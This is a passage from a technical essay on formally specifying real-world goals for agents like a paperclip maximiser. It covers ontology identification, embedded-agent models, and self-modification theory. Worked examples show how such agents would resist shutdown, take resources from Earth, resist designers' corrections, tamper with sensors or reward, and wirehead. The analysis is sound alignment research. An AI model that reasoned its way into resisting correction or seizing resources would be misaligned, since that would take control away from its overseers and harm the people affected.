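$$10{,}000\times\Bigl(0.01\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.01}+0.99\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.99}\Bigr)\approx 808\text{ bits}$$

compared with a program that predicts every label, including the wrong ones. Training would then favour the direct translator only if it were more than 808 bits shorter. With ten times as many labels and the same error rate, it would have to be more than 8,000 bits shorter.

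If the designers used only examples they were certain about, both programs would get them all right, and the choice would depend on which program is simpler. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about learning a concept from a limited set of human answers, doubted that simplicity would favour the direct translator, because it might have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model. A strict limit on complexity could then rule it out. More labels of the same kind can't settle this, because both programs give the same answers on those examples. The designers would have to examine how the reporter gets its answers, which requires some understanding of the model it reads.

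### Is specification in advance possible even in principle?

A forum user called mlogan thought that most discussions of AI risk had skipped a step. They start with a superintelligence whose utility function is 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise, and then explain how badly this would go. In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan asked how anyone would give it that function in the first place, and considered five answers:

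1. Define "having coffee" in terms of atoms. It is hard to see how to begin. Nobody would try to define a cat by a formula about pixels, and anyone who could do so wouldn't need an image recognition system.
2. Let the AI try things and tell it each time whether you have coffee. This may work, but it is training, so nobody has specified the function in advance.
3. Ask for coffee in English. The AI then needs the goal of turning English sentences into utility functions and maximising them, which looks much harder to formalise than coffee.
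4. Ask in a formal language. Somebody still has to formalise "I have coffee".
5. Point out that a human could decide to pursue coffee at any cost, so such agents are possible. But this person would either have to formalise the goal or rely on an intuitive sense of what having coffee means.

Games and mathematics are exceptions, because a goal like "win at chess" refers to a formal system. For everything else, mlogan suspected that proofs about utility functions may not apply, and that safety depends on how we train AI and what values it picks up.

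One commenter agreed that this is most of the difficulty of alignment, and referred to ontology identification. Another pointed out that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, chooses winning moves without any idea of what Go is, and thought a paperclip maximiser probably wouldn't know it was maximising paperclips either. mlogan answered that this missed the point, because we don't know how to specify even a bad goal like "maximize paperclips", or how to install it if we did.

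*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the design of agents like AIXI. It argues that it is extremely difficult or impossible to build in a function that gives a consistent value to any state of the world when the goals and environment are complex, as they are for almost everything people would want from an advanced AI.

These arguments make a strong case that nobody knows how to specify an agent that cares about the real world, but they don't prove that it is impossible. The glider maximiser that knows it lives in the Game of Life has a goal, specified in advance, about a world outside its sensors. The difficulty arises when the agent can change its model, and natural latents show that some concepts survive at least some changes.

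The sceptics may also be asking for too much. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects "reductive utility", the assumption that a rational agent's preferences must be a function of the complete physical state of the universe. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without this assumption, in which an agent assigns values to propositions such as "there are a million paperclips". A proposition's value is the average of the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. An agent could then value paperclips without a final theory of physics. But the value it gave to paperclips in general would not determine how much it valued each kind. If it learned of two equally likely kinds, a general value of 10 could mean 10 for each, or 20 for one and nothing for the other.

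The most common reply to the sceptics is that people keep their goals when their theory of physics changes. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. Office managers kept ordering paperclips in the 1920s, when physicists replaced their theory of the atom. Someone who learns that ghosts don't exist will usually go on looking after their family, because few of their goals depended on ghosts.

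Some changes in how people understand the world do more damage to their goals. *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that came from their old view of life. *ontology identification* describes people who despair on hearing that everything is only atoms. Their desires respond to the brain's built-in representation of a person, which a description of atoms doesn't trigger.

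The human example shows that a physical system can keep caring about things in the world while its theories change, but it doesn't answer mlogan, because nobody wrote people's goals down in advance. People acquired them through evolution and upbringing, and attached them to everyday objects that every later theory of physics had to account for. People also rarely pursue a single goal far enough for its edge cases to matter. An office manager who wants 500 paperclips doesn't have to decide whether a microscopic one would count, but an agent about to turn a planet into paperclips does.

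## Placing the agent inside the world it cares about

Suppose the designers have taught their agent to recognise paperclips in any model of the world it may come to believe. Its utility function counts paperclips and doesn't mention the agent, so it would want to keep running only if it predicted that this would lead to more paperclips. The usual assumption that it would resist being switched off therefore depends on that prediction.

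AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) restate it conditionally in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, saying that a paperclip maker has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it.

### Two expected counts

Let $N$ be the total number of paperclips that will ever exist. The agent has a reason to keep its machine running if

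$$E[N\mid \text{the machine keeps running}]\;>\;E[N\mid \text{the machine stops}]$$

The agent can work out the two sides correctly only if its model represents the machine that runs it and predicts what happens after that machine stops.

For example, a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has enough wire for 1,000 days. If it stops, people will use the same wire to make 200 a day by hand over the same 1,000 days. The machine also contains enough steel for 500 paperclips. The table compares the expectations of an agent whose model includes the machine with those of a dualistic agent, which plans as though it will keep acting whatever happens to its hardware.

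| | Machine keeps running | People switch it off | People melt it down for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is in the model | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,500 |
| Machine is not in the model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,500 |

The first agent would give up as many as 800,000 paperclips to avoid being switched off, while the second would give up none and would help to melt down its own processor for the extra 500 paperclips. Both have the same goal, so the difference comes entirely from their models.

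Now suppose engineers want to replace the machine with one that makes 3,000 paperclips a day. The new machine needs the same site, and installing it will take 100 days. With plenty of wire, it would make 2,700,000 paperclips in the remaining 900 days, so the first agent should accept shutdown. If the agent thinks the new machine might fail and leave the site empty, it should still accept as long as the chance of success is above 37%.

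The agent would prefer to keep both machines if there were a second site. It would also object if the new machine were going to make staples. Once the wire has run out for good, the agent would rather turn the old machine into 500 paperclips than keep it. A paperclip maximiser therefore protects itself only as long as staying intact leads to more paperclips than using its parts for something else.

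### Taking resources from regions the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn Omohundro's arguments into theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state $s_i$, and give the agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, which it can allocate to any region. More resources allow more actions. Its actions in one region can affect the others only through this pool. The agent knows how every action will turn out and picks the best strategy it can carry out.

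Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider a region the agent doesn't value, where $U_i$ is the same for every state. A "cheap lunch" is a plan in that region that may borrow resources but eventually returns them, like building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without outside resources. They prove that if a cheap lunch yields enough resources to carry out some strategy elsewhere that is worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

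This is easy to check in their toy example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region containing 0, 0, 1 but not a second region containing 1, 0, 1. If it leaves the second region alone, the best it can do is burn one zero in the first region and use the energy to flip the other, which leaves two 1s. If it burns two bits in the second region instead, it can flip both zeros in the first and end up with three 1s.

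Caring a little about the second region doesn't protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to an agent whose utility differs by $\Delta u_i$ between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources if the strategy they make possible is worth more than $u+\Delta u_i$. In the example, if each 1 in the second region is worth $w$, then $\Delta u_i=3w$, and the theorem guarantees burning whenever $3>2+3w$, or $w<\tfrac13$. An agent with a higher $w$ may also interfere, to rearrange the region to suit itself.

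In the model, the agent leaves Earth alone only if stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yielded. That yield would include sunlight, about $10^7$ joules a day for each square metre of land. Some people expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because space contains far more energy than Earth, but the agent can take both. Others expect an AI to trade with people, which the agent does only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force.

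The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and most of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. The theorems assume an agent that knows everything relevant and maximises perfectly, so they don't show what a limited system would discover or manage to do. They also assume independent regions, which is unrealistic because real physics has no such boundaries.

Self-preservation is hard to model mainly because the agent isn't in any of the regions. It chooses actions from outside, so there is no machine for it to protect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could add a rule that the agent loses all useful actions when some region enters a certain state, and call this death. The agent would then avoid that state whenever it still had something worth doing. But they consider this crude because the designer has to specify in advance which state counts as death. They would prefer a model in which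 the agent is part of the environment.

Soares had written in his earlier report that such a model requires the agent to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

### Linking physics to experience

A model of the universe lists physical things, such as atoms and voltages, while the agent's evidence consists of inputs, such as a sequence of colours. To test the model, the agent needs a rule that connects the two. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis when the agent treats it as open to doubt and revision. For example, the agent might hypothesise that it sees magenta whenever the tile to its left is grey.

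AIXI's bridge is fixed because the environment can affect AIXI only through the input tape. An agent with this bridge can predict strange inputs, but it cannot represent a pill that erases its memory or a hardware change that turns colours into smells.

Bensinger's example of an alternative is Cai, an agent that lives on a grid of tiles and wants as many grey tiles as possible. Cai is itself a block of tiles, with a sensor on the left and a motor on the right. Its bridge hypotheses connect what it sees to the sensor tile and what it decides to the motor tile. It can then reason as follows:

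1. If something breaks the sensor tile, its beliefs will match the world less well.
2. Its motor will then act on worse beliefs.
3. There will be fewer grey tiles, so it should protect the sensor.

Nobody has told Cai to value its sensor. The same reasoning applies to any other part of its body that affects the number of grey tiles, including the part that stores its goal. To predict what the anvil would do to it, Cai also needs bridge hypotheses in which some physical states correspond to no experience. Without them, it would expect to keep seeing colours after the anvil flattened it.

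A commenter objected that an ordinary agent can already represent its destruction as a state of the world in which it permanently loses the ability to achieve its goals. Bensinger agreed, but he wanted an agent that could work out everything useful about the physical conditions its thinking depends on, and death is only one case. If the agent can't do this, programmers have to anticipate each danger and teach it to avoid the perceptions associated with that danger.

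He also doubted that a dualistic agent with a real-world goal would be safe from delusion. In the comments he mentioned Mennen's agent, which scores the program that runs the world. An agent like that might think that hacking its camera changes the world rather than just its inputs, and expect the paperclips it sees there to exist. A correct count of the paperclips in each program would prevent this, but a dualistic agent's programs may describe its own camera badly.

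Another commenter thought the blind spot could make a dualistic AI safer. If the AI wanted more computing power, it might reprogram the nearest computer, which would be the one running it, and so destroy itself before it became dangerous. Bensinger thought it more likely that such systems would never become generally intelligent.

The agent also needs a prior over bridge hypotheses. If the prior doesn't penalise complicated bridges, a universe of a single stone could explain every experience, with a separate rule to connect each atom to each memory. A prior that allows only the simplest bridges will lead the agent to conclude that the world is made of colours. Bensinger left even the theory of how bridge hypotheses should work as an open problem.

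### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already taken a different approach by removing the boundary that a bridge would have to cross. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where anything might read or alter them, while an outside computer still ran the code. They then removed the outside computer, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's computation.

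In the final version, $\pi_1$ is the string of bits that the programmers place in the environment at the start, and $\pi_t$ is what occupies the agent's place at step $t$. The best initial string is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\ell}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ is the programmers' best model of the universe, $u$ is the utility at each step, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight that keeps the total finite. The initial string can be at most $\ell$ bits long, because without a limit the best string might be infinite. The formula has no separate actions or inputs. Physics acts on the bits, and the bits affect the rest of the universe just as any other part of it does.

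Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent that is a square of cells in the Game of Life. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time, perhaps by learning to dodge gliders. Orseau and Ring also let $\pi_t$ grow to cover the whole grid after the first step, so that $u$ could count all the live cells in the universe, or all the gliders, or paperclips in a world that has them.

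The agent then protects itself because surviving lets it make more paperclips, even though $u$ gives no credit for survival itself. Suppose one program makes 10 paperclips per step and has a 10% risk of destruction after each step, while another puts part of its effort into defence, makes 6 per step and has a 2% risk. Ignoring the weights $\gamma_t$, the first makes 100 paperclips on average before it is destroyed and the second makes 300, so the formula selects the second.

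But the programmers choose $\pi^*$, and Orseau and Ring point out that neither $u$ nor the weights need appear anywhere inside it. The chosen string could be an agent that reasons about paperclips, or a rigid mechanism that happens to suit this universe. Orseau and Ring see it as an advantage that they don't have to explain how an agent should reason about itself, since the best string will reason about itself as much as is useful. They also admit that nobody knows much about $\rho$.

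Wyeth and Hutter think the model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence, although it seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a specification of a paperclip maximiser, because the formula defines which machine would be best to build for making paperclips if all the probabilities were known, but not how that machine should form beliefs, compare plans or predict its own destruction.

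### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter wanted to change AIXI as little as possible. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only its inputs. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and inputs, as though the same laws might produce both. If $h$ is the history before step $t$, it predicts the next input with

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

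In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent does. If two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one gives an action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, then taking that action makes the first nine times as likely as the second. Joint AIXI could therefore learn that Armstrong's second button explained its destructive actions, which ordinary AIXI could not.

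The change can make the agent worse at predicting its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. The program "copy the action" is very short, so ordinary AIXI soon expects to get back whatever it outputs. They prove that joint AIXI fails to learn this on some infinite sequence of actions. The total probability it assigns to the rewards it receives goes to zero, and its predictions never converge to certainty.

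The repair is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)}{\sum_{e'}\xi_U(e'\mid h\,a_t)}$$

With this normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every computable environment without randomness, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

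Normalisation fixes the failure without changing the odds between the two rewards, so joint AIXI must already have been learning that the wrong digit was unlikely. The probability it failed to assign to the right digit was the semimeasure's missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. Normalisation ignores that possibility, so a designer who uses it has to represent the agent's death in some other way.

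The failure may never happen in practice, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose the sequence of actions used in the proof. That sequence is uncomputable, and an adversary chooses it to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Predicting its own actions also doesn't make joint AIXI avoid the anvil, because it still plans by taking a maximum over its future actions. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the anvil breaking its processor, which would leave its output permanently blank and earn it nothing. In the other 1% of cases, it would survive, move its arm and earn 100. When it evaluates the plan "drop the anvil, then move the arm", it conditions on the arm having moved. A broken processor can't move the arm, so the agent values the rest of the plan at 100, as though it had survived.

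One solution is for the agent to choose only its next action and predict the later ones. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent called Self-AIXI that does this. It is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. An agent with a joint predictor $P$ could value an action in the same way:

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,a)\Bigl[r+\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid h,a,e)\,Q(h\,a\,e,\,a')\Bigr]$$

The second sum averages over what the agent expects to do, whereas AIXI would take a maximum. The agent assigns a probability of at least 99% to a blank output after the anvil drops, so dropping it is worth about 1 instead of 100. This gives the agent a reason to keep its processor intact, provided that the anvil breaks the processor in at least one of its hypotheses.

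### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Designers can't bring AIXI into its own list of hypotheses just by adding more powerful programs, because the agent that averages over the longer list is also harder to compute and still falls outside the list.

Reflective oracles break this cycle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, which prevents a paradox when a program asks about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and no answer is wrong.

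Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such an oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments that contain agents like itself. This agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they can include the true world. Later work found a reflective oracle that an algorithm can approximate in the limit, a better result than anyone has shown for ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own thinking.

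*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", which include the agent, its way of learning, and any other agents. Each hypothesis predicts both the agent's inputs and its actions. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the correct ones. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

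They developed the framework mainly for worlds with several learning agents, where each has to predict others that are predicting it. A simplicity prior makes these agents expect others to resemble them. If an agent takes 10,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it might take 10,100 bits, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size would take about 20,000. Other things being equal, the prior gives the universe with copies $2^{9900}$ times the weight of the other.

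This affects what the agent does as well as what it believes. Suppose a machine and its copy each decide whether to share their wire. If both share, each gets a reward of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by keeping its wire. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's may do better by sharing. If it thinks the other will match its choice with probability $p$, sharing is worth $3p$ and keeping the wire is worth $5-4p$, so it shares when $p$ is above about 71%. Two paperclip maximisers that valued each other's output would not face this dilemma, because each would add up both totals.

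Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of its world. But it can interfere with self-preservation. Suppose machines that order spare parts are usually the ones about to break down. An agent that didn't know its own condition might avoid ordering parts because doing so would be evidence that it was about to break down, even though the parts would help. Good sensors on its own hardware would remove much of this problem, since the agent would then learn nothing new about its condition from placing the order.

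The framework lets a reward maximiser model itself as part of the world, but it doesn't turn reward into a real-world goal. To specify a paperclip maximiser, designers would still have to replace the reward with a score for each universe, as Mennen did for environment programs.

### Goals about which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a more radical step with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory they published in late 2021 and Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). They object to bridge rules partly because an event can be simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs but complicated to describe in terms of physics. For example, throwing a towel over a camera gives no reason to doubt physics. But "all the camera's pixels go black" is a short description of an input, so a dualistic agent gives a fair amount of weight to hypotheses in which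 the world starts to behave differently at that point.

Their agent has no fixed bridge. A hypothesis consists of a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states, described in whatever terms suit the theory, and a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The agent applies a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to this belief to work out which programs the universe runs. It locates itself in the world by determining where the universe runs the agent's code, and on which inputs.

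The simplest case has one program that outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is lit with a probability of 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if the output is 0. The lamp would be lit in at least 20% of cases either way, and unlit in at least 10%. In the other 70%, the lamp's state depends on the output, so something in the universe must have computed it. In general, if $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the two distributions over physical states, the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most

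$$1-d_{TV}(\phi(0),\phi(1))$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0.7 in this example.

This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. An agent that knows that $2+2=4$ can't ask what the world would be like if the program for $2+2$ gave another answer, so every universe would seem to run that program. Infra-Bayesian theory therefore replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. The agent also stays uncertain in this way about its own choices, so it can meaningfully ask what would happen if it acted differently.

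An agent's goal is a loss function that depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. To specify a goal about paperclips, designers would pick a theory of physics in which they can define a paperclip. A history full of paperclips then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The agent can change its own theory of physics from atoms to quantum fields without changing this goal, since the goal never refers to $\Phi$. Kosoy and Appel write out a version for an agent that maximises gliders in the Game of Life, which answers much of Yudkowsky's challenge. They leave open what to do if the theory that defines the goal involves chance.

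This approach also makes the comparison of two counts possible, because if the machine stops, the universe no longer runs the agent's code on later inputs, and the agent's policy for those inputs makes no difference. But the approach seems to change what the agent wants. A computer that simulated a paperclip factory in enough detail would run the relevant computation just as a real factory does. Kosoy and Appel accept that value belongs to computations rather than physical states, but an agent that filled the world with such computers would not be the paperclip maximiser in the story.

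The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. The bridge transform can establish that the universe definitely runs a program, but it can never rule out that the universe runs more, because a closer look at the physics might reveal further computations. As a result, only loss functions that never increase when the universe runs more computations make a difference. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If $A$ and $B$ are two computations the agent cares about, and their outputs are fixed, then

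$$L(\text{neither})\;\ge\;L(A)\;\ge\;L(A\text{ and }B)$$

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. People don't seem to have preferences like this, since most can imagine a world so miserable that it would be better if it didn't exist. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that people should accept the odd consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this mismatch the strongest objection to the theory.

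The restriction matters little for a paperclip maximiser, because another factory never makes the outcome worse by its standards. It could still accept being shut down in favour of a better machine, because its own death is not the worst outcome for it. But designers could not use this theory to build an agent that wanted a world without paperclips, because the theory requires an empty universe to be at least as bad as one full of paperclips.

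## Keeping the same goal through self-modification

An agent whose model includes its own hardware can predict what would happen if it, or something else, rewrote the part of its memory that stores its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser finds a command that would make it value staples instead. If it runs the command, the world will contain many staples and few paperclips. Its current utility function gives that future a low score, but its new one would give it a high score. The designers have to specify which function the agent uses to decide whether to run the command. They also have to specify how the agent predicts its later actions, because after the change it will choose actions that lead to more staples.

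### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will want to preserve its utility function, because pursuing some other goal is a poor way to achieve the one it has. He imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would start working against its original goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same argument about the paperclip maximiser, which has an incentive to prevent a change of goal because it predicts that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

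Omohundro expected such agents to have a strong reason to rewrite their own code, because a better algorithm benefits an agent for the rest of its existence. But a rewrite that subtly altered the agent's goal would do damage for just as long, so he expected agents to study themselves carefully and write out their goals explicitly before changing their code. He also thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification, because an agent with a revulsion against changing its own code could build another machine to run the changed version.

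The argument assumes that the agent judges the change by its current goal. Omohundro warned that a chess robot whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins will increase the number directly, and he thought a goal about the world would avoid this. But designers can define a good goal and still write a planning rule that leads the agent to discard it.

### Three ways to judge a changed future

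Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and looked for the cases where it fails. In their model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;u_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check a_t$, affects the world. The second part, $u_{t+1}$, is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent keeps its goal by choosing $u_{t+1}=u_t$. Each utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later scores count for less.

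Write $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, leaving out the record of modifications. Let $E_{\text{same}}$ be the expectation if the agent's present policy, its rule for choosing actions, goes on choosing every action. Let $E_{\text{changed}}$ be the expectation if each action comes from whatever policy the agent has by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which give an action these values:

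- The hedonistic agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have at that moment: $Q^{\text{he}}=E_{\text{same}}\bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\bigr]$.
- The ignorant agent scores everything with its present function and assumes that its present policy will stay in charge: $Q^{\text{ig}}=E_{\text{same}}\bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\bigr]$.
- The realistic agent also scores everything with its present function, but it predicts what its changed self would do: $Q^{\text{re}}=E_{\text{changed}}\bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\bigr]$.

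### A change that costs 100 paperclips

For simplicity, suppose a machine scores only the final outcome, with a utility of $N/2000$ for $N$ paperclips. If it keeps this utility function, it will make 1,000 paperclips. It could instead install one that scores every outcome 1, but it would then have no reason to work carefully and would make only 900.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
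|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.45 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent would make the change even if it meant losing all 1,000 paperclips, because its new function would also give an empty warehouse a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command to set its own utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody undoes the command. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what determines which of these happens.

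The ignorant agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips either way, because it assumes that it will still choose the best actions for paperclips after the change. It has no motive to change its goal or to keep it, so it could lose the goal by accident. It does count the wire that the change itself uses or saves. It would refuse a change that used up the wire for 100 paperclips, but accept one that saved enough wire for one extra paperclip, because it would then expect to make 1,001. Dualistic agents are typically ignorant in this sense, which fits Armstrong's conclusion that AIXI wouldn't protect its utility function from a button that flips it.

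Only the realistic agent compares 1,000 paperclips with 900, which is the comparison in Omohundro's argument.

### What the theorem guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$, then every later policy $\pi_t$ that it installs does equally well by the original goal. On every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

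The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent installed a policy that would respond badly to some possible next input. The agent gives every input a nonzero probability, so this policy would have lower expected utility than the one it replaced, and installing it would not have been optimal.

The realistic agent can rewrite itself in useful ways, such as speeding up a calculation. Its utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty would be hard to write without also forbidding useful changes. The agent may also install code that would behave badly in situations it can no longer reach. For example, after building its factory in the north, it could install a program that would have run a southern factory badly.

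Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that some optimal policy never modifies itself. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which has many other optimal policies that do modify themselves, so the result doesn't rule out an agent choosing one of those. The 2016 theorem covers all of the realistic agent's optimal policies.

The theorem doesn't cover false evidence. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone but might tamper with the program that reports the state of the board, much as other agents use a delusion box. The theorem also uses the original utility function as the standard, so if the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any built-in exploration, since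 random experiments usually lower expected utility.

### The simpleton gambit

An agent can keep its goal but give up its ability to pursue it. Orseau and Ring described such a case in 2011, the simpleton gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a higher reward than it could get in any other way, but in return it must turn itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts, and if it is mistaken about the offer, it gets very little and can do nothing about it afterwards.

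According to Everitt and colleagues, Orseau and Ring used value functions equivalent to the realistic agent's. So their agents should accept exactly when the offer is good by their present goals, and what counts as good depends on the agent. We can work this out for the four agents in Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box:

- The reward-seeking agent accepts, because the promised reward is higher than anything it could earn with its abilities intact.
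- The goal-seeking agent accepts if the deal meets its condition sooner than it could itself. It gets its utility only once, so it has no use for its abilities afterwards.
- The prediction-seeking agent needs a promise of observations so regular that even a simpleton's predictions would count as correct.
- The knowledge-seeking agent would want information. A simpleton can't run experiments, so the offer would have to include observations that rule out more hypotheses than the agent could rule out by its own efforts.

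A realistic paperclip maximiser would agree to become a simpleton in exchange for enough paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it stays as it is, and a trader offers to make 1,500,000 if it becomes a simpleton. If a dishonest trader would make none, the maximiser should accept when it thinks the trader is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. It values only real paperclips, so it would gain nothing by becoming a simpleton that merely believed it had 1,500,000.

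### Four agents with changing goals

In 2012, Heinisch examined a version of the gambit in which the promised utility comes from a new utility function. She imagined a screen that shows the agent its goal, which can change from one cycle to the next. Agent 1, like the ignorant agent, pursues the goal now on the screen and acts as if it would never change. Agent 2, which resembles the hedonistic agent, tries to maximise its utility at each future moment, as measured by the goal on the screen at that moment. Agent 3 judges the whole history by the goal on the screen in the last cycle.

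Agent 3 always accepts the gambit, since only its final utility function counts. Agent 2 accepts if it gains more from having maximal utility later than it loses according to the present screen. Heinisch compared this to people who choose bliss over the ability to achieve anything further. She rejected Agent 1 because it prepares for opportunities it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it wireheads whenever it can. That left Agent 2, and she asked readers to point out its flaws.

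One commenter replied that whenever Agent 2 could influence its own goal, it would steer towards utility functions that easily give large values. Another proposed a fourth agent, which predicts what its changed self will choose but scores those choices by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues named this the realistic agent four years later. Heinisch wrote that it was no longer really AIXI and she wasn't sure what to do with it, but she liked it.

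An example from the same discussion shows how the agents differ when they can't prevent the change. The agent chooses A or B twice, and a program replaces the agent's payoffs between the two choices.

| Choices | Original payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The ignorant agent starts with A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After the change it prefers B, so it gets −1 by the original goal. The hedonistic agent also starts with A, because it expects a payoff of 10 under the new goal, and it too gets −1 by the original goal. The realistic agent predicts that its changed self will choose B either way, so it starts with B and gets 1.

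If the realistic agent could stop the program, it would get 10 instead of 1, so it would give up to 9 to keep its goal. It has the same incentive when the program is a correction from its designers.

### Resisting a correction or ignoring it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction for agents that maximise the output of a reward function. The remedy described earlier was to score plans by the current reward function. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function then, an agent at step $k$ maximises

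$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

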